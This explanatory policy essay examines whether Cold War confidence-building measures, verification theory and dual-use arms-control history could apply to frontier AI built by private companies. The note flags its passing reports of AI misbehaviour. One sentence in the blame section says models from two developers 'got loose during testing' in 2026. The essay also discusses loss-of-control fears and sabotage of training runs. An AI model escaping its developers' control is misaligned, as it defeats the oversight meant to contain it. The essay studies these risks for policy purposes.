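# Confidence-building measures between states and privately built general-purpose AI

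## What are confidence-building measures, and what did the classic ones take for granted?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a usually voluntary step that helps rival states judge each other's intentions and activities without requiring them to give up any arms. Examples include hotlines between leaders, advance notices of missile tests and invitations to watch army exercises. The United States, the Soviet Union and European states worked out most of the well-known CBMs between 1963 and 1990, for armies and missiles that governments owned. Diplomats and researchers now want similar measures for artificial intelligence, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a line for reporting AI incidents. But private companies build the most capable AI, and a tax office and an air force can both use the same system.

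CBMs address the danger that one state will misread another's actions. In 1983 the Soviet side thought a large NATO exercise might be cover for a nuclear first strike, so it raised its alert levels and mobilised units, according to *Counting weapons, building peace*, an article by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the 57-state body behind most of Europe's CBMs. Neither side had been seeking a war, though historians disagree about how close they came to one.

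Definitions of confidence-building measures vary in breadth. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, quotes a standard UN definition that begins with "planned procedures to prevent hostilities" and also covers escalation, tension and mutual trust. Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses an older, narrower definition, which focuses on a rival's desire to know whether a state's announced intentions are honest and what its armed forces are doing.

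Arms control, unlike a CBM, limits the arms themselves. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set binding ceilings on tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment. After the Bosnian war, three former Yugoslav parties accepted similar ceilings and, by the OSCE's count, had eliminated more than 6,500 heavy weapons by November 1997. Under a CBM, a state keeps all its tanks and only gives its neighbours some information about them. In verification, inspectors check whether a state has kept to its limits.

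In practice, the distinction between CBMs and arms control is not always clear. Kennedy (1963), announcing the Moscow hotline, called it a step forward in "arms control and disarmament", though it limited nothing, and the European CBMs of the 1980s included inspections.

### Five families

Communication lines came first. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet governments saw how slowly their messages travelled. The following June they signed the US-Soviet *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which set up a teletype link between Washington and Moscow. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup, and each side wrote in its own language. The United States used the link during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to explain the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean, and it came into use again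 during the 1973 war. This is evidence that leaders found the link useful, though it is harder to know whether it averted anything.

Advance notification means telling a rival about an event before its sensors detect it. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1988) requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the date, launch area and impact area. For a launch from a submarine, the notice need only name a quarter of the ocean, or a particular sea or bay, so that it doesn't reveal the submarine's position. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) reports that Washington and Moscow still exchange these notices.

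Information exchanges follow a fixed schedule rather than being triggered by events. On 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to exchange lists of them every 1 January, so that each would know which sites were off limits. They have done so since 1992, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026). The 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row, according to *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) from News On AIR, the Indian state broadcaster. The exchanges continued despite a war at Kargil in 1999 and further clashes in May 2025.

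Observation and visits let foreign officers see military activity in person. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, signed by 35 states, only encouraged governments to invite observers to their manoeuvres. The *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (U.S. Department of State, 1986), agreed by the same 35 states, made the invitation compulsory for exercises above 17,000 troops. The states also accepted on-site inspections with no right of refusal, which became possible only when Moscow dropped its objections late that summer.

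Constraint measures restrict the size, timing or place of an activity. The Stockholm states agreed not to hold exercises of more than 40,000 troops without announcing them a year ahead, or of more than 75,000 without announcing them two years ahead. They gave up the option of assembling a very large force at short notice and calling it training, but did not reduce the size of their armies. Puscas notes that constraints have been less common than openness or cooperation measures, have appeared mostly in bilateral or regional deals, and have often been tied to notification.

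The UN's repository of military CBMs also has five categories, but it groups hotlines, notices and data exchanges into one and adds military education and joint institutions.

### How the Vienna Document handles an exercise

The fullest set of these rules is the Vienna Document, which the European and North American states adopted in 1990 and revised in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. It is politically binding, which means no court can enforce it. It covers mainly ground forces and includes rules on exercises and a yearly exchange of data on armed forces. The troop and tank numbers that trigger its duties have fallen over time. The 2011 figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023).

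| Agreement | Notice required from | Days of notice | Observers invited from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki 1975 | over 25,000 troops | 21 | voluntary |
| Stockholm 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 | 17,000 troops |
| Vienna 1990 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 | 17,000 troops |
| Vienna 2011 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |

The 2011 version also has thresholds for armoured combat vehicles (500) and artillery pieces (250), and lower ones for landings from the sea or air.

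Suppose a state plans an exercise with 18,000 troops and 320 tanks, to begin on 1 September. An exercise that large requires advance notice and an invitation to observers under both the 1990 and 2011 versions of the Vienna Document. The steps below follow the 1990 text, which the online archive CVCE reproduces.

The state lists the exercise in an annual calendar, which it sends to all the others by 15 November of the year before. It sends a written notice by 21 July, 42 days before the start. The notice gives the purpose of the exercise, the level of command, the number of troops, tanks, helicopters and large guns, the area in geographic coordinates, and the dates of each phase. The state sends invitations with the notice, and the invited states have 21 days to reply. Each may send two observers, who may bring their own binoculars, cameras and night-vision devices if the host approves them.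 The host gives the observers a map, briefs them every day and takes them to see the units, so that they can confirm that the activity is "non-threatening in character". It may keep them out of restricted sites.

A government that doubts what another state has told it can ask to inspect, on the ground or from the air. The other state must agree, but only to three inspections a year and one from any single state. Larger exercises require longer warning. Under the 1990 text, a state must declare any exercise of more than 40,000 troops by 15 November two calendar years earlier.

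The rules have a gap for exercises that commanders order without warning their own troops. The state need only report such an exercise when it begins, and observers have no right to attend unless it lasts more than 72 hours.

A bigger weakness is that these measures depend on the parties wanting to take part. Several states used the document's procedure for questioning unusual activity when Russia massed forces near Ukraine in April and December 2021. The Berlin research institute SWP (2025) recounts that Russia suspended inspections in January 2022, a month before the invasion, officially because of the pandemic. Russia stopped applying the document altogether that March, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025), though many other states still apply it. The rules are meant for governments that have not decided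 on war but worry that the other side has, so they were never likely to stop a government that had already decided to invade.

### How a frontier model is made and run

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means people can use it for many civilian and military tasks without rebuilding it for each.

To make a general-purpose AI model, a developer, nearly always a company, buys or rents many thousands of specialised processors and links them in data centres. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then train the model further on tasks such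 as writing working code, strengthening whatever led to good results. The total number of arithmetic operations used in training is called the training compute, and it is a common rough measure of the size of the effort.

Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, which takes in text or images and produces answers or actions. Engineers call this inference. An operator can serve millions of users by running copies of the file on many machines at once. Most leading companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

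### Five assumptions

The defence ministry that gives notice of the 1 September exercise also commands the 18,000 troops, so if it promises that they will go home on a certain date, it can order them home. The Vienna rules assume throughout that the state owns what it reports on. But a company decides when to start training a frontier model, when to release it and who gets access. Its government may be a customer or a regulator, and may know a lot or very little about the company's plans, but it does not hold those plans itself.

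The object also has to be something an outsider can see and count. Observers from two hostile countries, watching from the same hill, will count about the same number of tanks. Visitors to a data centre could count the chips, but that would not tell them what the model running on those chips can do, and reading the model's weights would not help much either. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, raises the concern that governments will find it harder to judge who is stronger as military strength moves into software. It also allows that AI could make armies easier to assess by sifting intelligence.

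Miotto points out that the Vienna Document does not cover military AI, and suggests that confidence-building measures could track the drones that use it. When a drone with AI navigation appears at a border, the neighbours may care more about why it is there than about how well its software works. This seems right for drones, but it helps less with a model that staff officers consult through a web page, because there is no vehicle to watch.

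The classic measures also assumed that military forces change slowly. An annual calendar and 42 days of notice make sense if what a state declares in November is still roughly true the next summer, and for armies it usually is. In 2012, the Vienna Document's last comprehensive update was thirteen years old, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012). People complained, but its categories, such as tanks, still applied. AI developers, by contrast, release new models within months of the previous ones. They can also change what an existing model does with a few days of extra training, or without changing its weights, by giving it new tools or more time to work on each problem.

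Negotiators could also distinguish military equipment from civilian equipment fairly easily. Civilians don't drive battle tanks, and the Vienna rules count only guns of 100 millimetres or more. Missiles were already a harder case, because a rocket built to carry a warhead can also put a satellite into orbit. The START I treaty of 1991 dealt with this by requiring notice of ballistic missile flights even when they were space launches. That works when there are few launches and everyone can see them. An army can use a frontier model without anyone first building a separate military version. The same weights can help an accountant or a targeting cell, depending on who is asking and what they ask for. CNAS compares AI in this respect to computers and the internal combustion engine.

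Finally, the rules assume that the object can be in only one place at a time. Notices give coordinates, and inspectors name an area and search it. A division that moves into Europe is no longer where it came from, and the state must give notice of its arrival if the force is large enough. But someone with access to a model's weights can copy them over a network while the original stays in place, and a stolen copy works as well as the developer's own. Once a company has published the weights, neither it nor its government can recall them. Using a copy at scale is harder, because running a large model for many users still takes a lot of expensive chips, which are housed in buildings at fixed locations.

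## What do governments fear from each other's AI, and what would reassure them?

Governments worry about each other's AI for several quite different reasons. A fact that would settle one worry often has no bearing on another, and in many cases the other government doesn't have that fact. By contrast, a 42-day notice of an army exercise addresses a single worry, that the exercise is cover for an attack, and the defence ministry that sends the notice knows whether it is.

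In the UNIDIR study, Puscas sorts the risks of military AI by why a system might fail and what happens when it does. The causes include attacks on the system during or after training, problems between the system and the people who work with it, and weaknesses that need no attacker, such as a badly specified goal or brittleness (the system works in familiar conditions but fails in slightly different ones). A failing system might send supplies to the wrong place, misidentify a target, steer a drone off course or prompt air defences to fire at something harmless. The setting matters as much as the fault. A planning error may concern nobody outside the headquarters, while a drone that strays over a border when tensions are high could do serious damage.

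Puscas's 2022 analysis works well for accidents in armed forces, but it covers only military systems. Much of what officials complained about in 2026 concerned civilian models that were working properly.

### What officials said in 2026

In March, US Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard told a House committee that China aims to replace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030, and that AI had already influenced targeting in recent conflicts (Gabbard, 2026). In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China (Lawder, 2026). At the time, American and Chinese delegations were discussing how to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists.

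In April, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article describing military AI as a key front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). In September he published another listing six risks, which Martin (2026) summarises in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Chen put political security first, fearing that "hostile forces" will use AI to spread rumours cheaply. He also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He did not allege that anyone had used them against China, nor did he mention China's own hacking. His other risks were espionage and data leaks, American technology controls, algorithms in "social governance", and AI's effect on military operations.

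President Xi Jinping called in July for measures "to forestall loss of control", in a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that favours international limits on AI, chose statements that suit its case. But Chinese experts have raised the same worry in technical work. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in a framework from China's most influential AI standards body.

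Each side also doubts that the other's AI companies are really civilian. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) describes a Communist Party that "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". Chinese readers can point to OpenAI's deal to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. An article on Fudan University's website reports the deal alongside a warning about an AI arms race.

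### Six fears

| Fear | Fact that would ease it | Who has the fact | Can they show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival suddenly gains a decisive lead | Its unreleased models are not far ahead, and no huge training run is under way | The company, though nobody knows what an unfinished run will produce | Partly, since big runs need a lot of chips and power |
| The rival's army or spies secretly use a civilian model | Which agencies use it, and for what | The government; the company may know part | Barely, because the proof sits in classified systems |
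| An accident or loss of control crosses borders | The developer can contain the model | The company knows its precautions; nobody knows how the model will behave in every situation | The precautions, yes; future behaviour, no |
| Someone steals the weights | Security would stop a skilled thief, and no thief has got in | The company, which may not notice a theft | Partly, through auditors, though the details would help a thief |
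| A government blames the wrong state for an AI attack | Who gave the model its instructions | The company, if the model ran on its service; otherwise perhaps only the attacker | Sometimes, with records the victim can check |
| A rival that expects to lose the race attacks first | It plans no attack and has no cause for one | Each government knows its own plans; companies know how close the race is | Poorly, because plans change |

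Chen's worry about political rumours is left out because Washington has no fact that would settle it. For the other fears, a government knows most of the answer only when the fear concerns its own agencies or war plans. Otherwise it has to ask a company, and on some points the company doesn't know either.

### Proving that AI work is harmless

Having a fact is one thing and getting a rival to believe it is another. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay from before the US election of November 2024, sets four tests for calling an AI developer or user "benign". Outsiders should have high confidence that:

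- it will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or guard its technology so poorly that a thief could;
- what it says about testing for risks and reducing them is complete and accurate;
- what it says about how people use its technology is complete and accurate;
- it has no current plan to harm others, and if that changed, there would be visible signs early enough to respond.

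The last test follows similar logic to the Vienna Document, which also lets a state change its mind but makes it hard to do so secretly.

Brundage says these tests are hard to pass because AI is general-purpose and because the evidence needed may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Volkswagen deceived regulators about emissions even though cars are much simpler than AI. But Brundage also points out that AI depends on inputs that outsiders can track, and that inspectors have learned to check nuclear and chemical sites without exposing all their secrets.

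His proposals include neutral auditors who vouch for a claim without releasing all the evidence, and exchanges of information in small reciprocal steps. He would begin with pilot projects on company systems and perhaps have militaries test each other's AI much later. His model is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested ways of detecting underground nuclear explosions. The pilots seem the most usable part for rival states. He also wants a global scheme of rewards for whistleblowers, which seems much less likely to work between the United States and China, because paying a country's engineers to tell foreigners about its secret data centres looks a lot like espionage to that country.

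Brundage leaves economic harm out of his definition, so an AI that helps one country outcompete another isn't a danger in his sense for that reason alone. A similar distinction appeared on 30 August 2026 in a post by Yuyuantantian, a social media account that is affiliated with China's state broadcaster CCTV and often signals official thinking. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the post demanded that all parties together draw a clear line between "genuine security threats" and "mere technological competition". The post also said that Washington must prove, before any substantive talks, that the same safety, disclosure and audit rules bind American companies.

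The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, welcomed the distinction as a basis for talks. Its report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also argues that the United States had mostly met the second demand, because the federal government had held back some American models, state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. This seems generous, since the report also describes the federal system for vetting new models as secret, and secret rules can't do much to reassure Beijing.

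The line between threat and competition is also hard to draw for an actual product, because both sides can call access to it a security matter. According to Bloomberg, Chinese officials fear that the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos as a weapon against China, and ask why Anthropic won't let China have it for normal purposes. An article in China-US Focus treats exclusion from advanced models as a grave danger to national security. Anthropic cited American national security when it blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services.

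### Blaming the wrong state

Suppose AI agents break into a Chinese grid operator's network and cut power to a city. Investigators can see what the agents did and which rented servers they came from, but not who was responsible. It could be the American military, a criminal gang or someone inside China, or a company's model could have got loose during testing, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did in July 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that governments may have little time or information to tell a technical failure from an attack, so an accident could bring retaliation.

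Beijing needs to know who, if anyone, gave the agents their instructions. If the agents ran on an American company's ordinary service, the company has records of the account. Such records can reveal a lot about a user. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) sorts people who misused Claude into suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. One Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, Martin reports. If someone had used those flaws against an American agency, people would naturally have suspected Chinese state hackers.

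To get such a fact to Beijing, the company has to spot the connection, its government has to agree to pass it on, and Chinese officials have to believe it. They may well doubt the company's word. The Yuyuantantian post accused Claude of covert monitoring, and Xiao recounts that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude. The company could support its claim by handing over the session's times, network addresses and commands, which Chinese investigators could compare with their own logs. A match would tie the account to the attack, though it wouldn't show who was paying the account's owner. If the attacker had run downloaded weights on private machines, no company would have these records.

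Even with these gaps, this is one of the easier fears to address, because a government that had nothing to do with an attack wants to prove it.

### A sudden lead, and the temptation to strike first

Suppose Beijing fears that an American company will soon have a model that can get through Chinese cyber defences at will. It would want to know what the company's unreleased models can do, whether the company is training something much larger, and what Washington would do with the result. The company could answer the first two questions and Washington the third, though Washington's intentions could change after the next election or crisis.

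Outsiders could check some of this. Daley (2026), a Canadian professor of AI, notes in his essay *Proving the Negative* that a large training run takes chips, power and coordination, so it can leave evidence before the model is finished. He concedes that such evidence would not show abilities gained without a new training run.

But an honest declaration that one side is far ahead would not reassure the other side, and may alarm it. In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. In one of them, the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules. Liang and Hu (2026) dismissed the paper as a product of worry about Chinese progress in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, an opinion piece in a Chinese newspaper. A military planner could just as easily read the paper as a statement of aims.

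In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that this fear could lead states to sabotage each other's AI projects. A state with vastly better AI than anyone else, they say, could dominate its rivals, or it could lose control of the system and endanger everybody. Either outcome would be bad for its rivals, so they would sooner stop the project than wait for it to succeed. Their options would range from spying and quiet cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical strikes on data centres. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think it can deter a reckless bid for dominance, because a state that expects sabotage has less to gain from trying.

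Deterring AI projects by threatening to sabotage or attack them depends on good information. A rival that can't tell how far a project has got may sabotage an ordinary commercial training run, or strike early for fear of striking too late. Notices of large training runs could prevent these mistakes, but a rival could also use them to time an attack. Disclosing a location is riskier for a data centre than for an army division, because the data centre can't move afterwards. A notice could omit the site, as notices of submarine missile launches omit the exact position, but this would give data centres less protection because satellites can find large ones anyway.

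### Why would the leader reassure anyone?

Daley also raises the objection that if a large enough lead brings a lasting and decisive advantage, giving warning weakens it. The country in front would then have no incentive to provide the warnings that the country behind wants. Some of Bessent's remarks are consistent with this reasoning. In May he said he doubted there would be AI talks with China if China were ahead. In September he ruled out a pause in development "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted by the Center for American Progress.

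The objection depends on the lead lasting, and the American lead of 2026 did not look secure. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, estimated in June that it was six to nine months. That month a new Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, won praise for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks by itself.

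Companies have begun to use AI to build its successors. If that speeds up progress enough, a short lead could become permanent. Nobody can check in advance whether this will happen, but whoever is ahead will be reluctant to give warnings if they believe it will, whether or not they are right.

The objection is serious for notices of large training runs, but weak against most of the other fears. The state leading in AI gains nothing when a rival blames it for a criminal's attack. It has the most valuable weights to steal, and if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, its data centres are the likeliest targets for sabotage. The Center for American Progress suspects that Beijing worries less about losing control of Chinese models than about an American company rushing out a dangerous one. If so, Washington has a practical reason to explain its companies' precautions.

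The country that leads in AI can also learn from talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This also gives Beijing a reason to be careful about what it says.

Daley thinks mutual warning of training runs is plausible if both sides expect to go on developing AI, neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the possible harm from an emergency response outweighs the benefit of secrecy. A government that discovered a rival's secret run might rush out its own models with little testing or start preparing sabotage, so a leader who takes that risk seriously may prefer to give notice. Daley points out that the warning must come before the developer has trained and copied the model, because after that it can only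 inform the other side.

Both governments clearly intend to keep developing AI, and a panicked response would plausibly be damaging, but the condition about a lasting monopoly is doubtful. Daley assumes a shared interest in warning but does not claim to have shown that it exists.

The September agreement requires much less. A few days before the summit, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) then announced a channel for "AI-related incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly the same except that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's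 preferred name for AI. Neither statement commits anyone to announce a training run. Both are limited to accidents and attacks, which even a country that expects to stay ahead has its own reasons to discuss.

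## Why is openness about dual-use software harder than openness about missiles?

A missile silo holds little of interest besides a missile, so a rival can count silos in satellite photographs and learn almost nothing else about the country. A general-purpose AI model shows no outward sign of what people use it for, and the computers that run it may serve both a defence ministry and several million ordinary customers. An outsider checking that nothing threatening is going on has to look closely, and will also see a lot that is unrelated to any threat.

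### Why states refuse inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit their forces because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war. A state could remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but it would risk giving away this information. Without such agreements, rivals miss a chance to avoid much of the cost of their militaries, about $2.7 trillion worldwide in 2016, without either side losing ground.

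In a formal model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Monitoring has to reveal enough that cheating isn't worthwhile (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned (the security requirement). A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both requirements.

Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the transparency requirement is:

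[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the new weapon within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both parties an arms race or a war. G is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, compared with its position if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

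With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the right side is 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so monitoring needs at least a one-in-three chance of catching the effort. If the weapon is worth 80 instead of 50, monitoring needs at least a two-in-three chance. If any monitoring with more than an even chance of success would leave the inspected state open to attack, only the first deal can work.

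The historical cases fit this reasoning fairly well. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see ships that large being built. Limits on air and land forces would have needed inspectors. Britain objected, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it wanted to keep that secret. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams.

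Negotiators can sometimes soften the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to police a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. For the 1987 treaty, American officials devised a missile-factory sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

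### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They don't think calling a technology "dual-use" helps much, because nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether its military and civilian versions are developed separately, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert one version into the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to see more.

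Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use a technology, and it is high for cheap technologies with many uses. When it is high, inspectors learn more about things outside the agreement, such as other weapons at the same site, the country's capacity to produce arms in wartime, or trade secrets.

| Combination | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Long-range rockets from 1970; space technology until 1970 | Agreements, at first without inspections |
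| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Nuclear technology; chemical weapons; biotechnology until 1953; long-range rockets until 1970; early firearms; hypersonic vehicles | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, some with intrusive inspections; none on the rest |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Sixteen technologies, including warships, aircraft, artillery and armoured vehicles | Agreements in many cases, with restricted inspections or none |
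| Hard to distinguish, many uses: the "dead zone" | Cyber weapons; drones from 2006; motor vehicles; biotechnology from 1953; space technology from 1970 | Only the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing inspection system |

Vaynman and Volpe study 24 technologies, which they divide into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. They tried to include every distinct type of weapon or weapon platform that states have used in the modern era, and checked their list against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. For each episode, they scored distinguishability as high or low, and scored integration the same way, separately for military and civilian use. Then they searched negotiating records for signs that governments had worried about detecting cheating or giving away secrets.

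The design is careful, but its measurements are imprecise. The scoring rules let the researcher decide which attributes matter most in each case. More than half of the episodes fall into a single row of the table, and only five are in the dead zone. One of those five is motor vehicles, which few governments would have wanted to restrict anyway.

A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so nuclear inspectors have to go inside. States accept this because inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft from visiting a nuclear plant. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they did not raise any wider military risk. Chemical weapons also had narrow military uses, but the chemical industry was widespread, and companies pressed for limits on inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons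 Convention to protect their trade secrets. AI companies would presumably press for similar limits.

Anti-satellite weapons were a much harder problem. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the two superpowers discussed a ban in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators kept asking for it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the Shuttle was a civilian vehicle but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to settle such questions could reveal too much about American military and civilian activity in space. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. Bad relations don't fully explain these failures, since the two countries signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles in June 1979.

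### How missiles became easier to limit

Missiles were once hard to distinguish from space rockets too. In January 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on American and Soviet numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. At the time, both countries launched spacecraft on rockets they had designed as missiles. The first Soviet satellite, Sputnik, flew on a modified R-7 missile, and American Mercury capsules flew on modified Atlas missiles. A 1962 American intelligence estimate found that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites.

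A freeze therefore had to cover space rockets too, or either side could have stockpiled them and fitted warheads later. Under the American plan, each country would declare its factories for both kinds of rocket, say how many space rockets it meant to build and why, and let observers examine each one before launch. The Soviet Union rejected inspections. American officials had private doubts too, and one internal paper warned that checks on re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might disclose sensitive information about American warheads. The negotiations failed.

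By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets looked different. Armed forces had put their missiles in hardened underground silos so they would survive an attack. Space agencies wanted to lift heavier loads, so their rockets grew larger, kept using liquid fuel and took off from well-known sites surrounded by equipment. American analysts could tell the two apart from a distance. In the arms talks of the 1970s, the United States stopped demanding inspections, and it agreed on limits with the Soviet Union.

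Coe and Vaynman instead credit the same success to spy satellites, which had improved enough since 1964 for each side to check the other without inspectors. Vaynman, writing with Volpe in another study, counters that American satellites had already found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, and that a 1971 intelligence estimate attributed the change to differences between the rockets. Both factors probably mattered, since a silo only helps if the other side can see it. Both sides also had more reason to want limits after the Cuban missile crisis and once their forces were roughly equal.

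### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Any sign that a system is military will probably be deep in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Because armed forces and businesses will use AI for so many things, that access could expose much more than the system under inspection. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

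Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, see no measurement that would reveal in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. They contrast this with nuclear inspections, where inspectors used a neutron-measuring device to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. Inspections may also expose more of an AI company's commercial secrets, since its source code, chips and models are most of what it has to sell. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says AI inspectors may need some access to these, while nuclear inspectors can do their work without seeing much of the valuable research.

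Vaynman and Volpe advise governments to manage behaviour instead of capability. States would agree on what they may do with AI and watch for the effects. A promise not to use AI agents against hospitals, for example, wouldn't require anyone to inspect a model. They admit that nobody can respond to a violation until the damage is done. With AI, the victim may also not know who was responsible.

They later proposed another remedy in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. It starts from the history of rockets. Moving missiles into silos made them easier to distinguish, although nobody did it to help arms control. Governments could deliberately make similar choices about AI. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree that weapons with AI must use separate hardware, isolated networks or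 a technical watermark. Companies would join to gain access to markets and government support.

A watermark might work for a missile with its own targeting software, but it looks much less promising for a general-purpose model, because armed forces want the same models that everyone else uses. It would also prove only that a marked system is military, while a suspicious government worries about unmarked systems, which could still be military or civilian.

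### Does the forecast apply to confidence-building?

The evidence for the dead zone comes from weapons. Vaynman and Volpe left out "enabling" technologies, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, which improve other equipment but aren't weapons themselves. They count AI as one of these, so none of their 29 episodes is a direct precedent for it.

Vaynman and Volpe's appendix quickly scores some of the technologies they excluded, and rates semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No agreements limit either technology, but Vaynman and Volpe warn against counting this as support for their theory. States had little to gain from restricting these technologies, so the lack of agreements may have nothing to do with inspections. The forecast for AI is a reasonable extrapolation, because the logic of the trade-off doesn't depend on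 the object being a weapon, but "insurmountable" is too strong a word for it.

Both technology and politics affect these outcomes. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals to sign agreements, some with very little monitoring.

More importantly for confidence-building measures, the theory is about limits that someone has to verify. A government that limits its arms is in danger if its rival cheats, but one that only receives a notice has given up no weapons, so it can live with more doubt. The sender can also choose what to leave out, as states do in their notices of submarine missile launches. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), writing about arms control for AI, point out that states have sometimes restrained themselves successfully under non-binding agreements or with no formal agreement. AMC Insights (2026), from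 Uppsala University, similarly concludes that reporting duties and agreed triggers carry over from arms control to AI regulation more easily than deep access to systems or training data.

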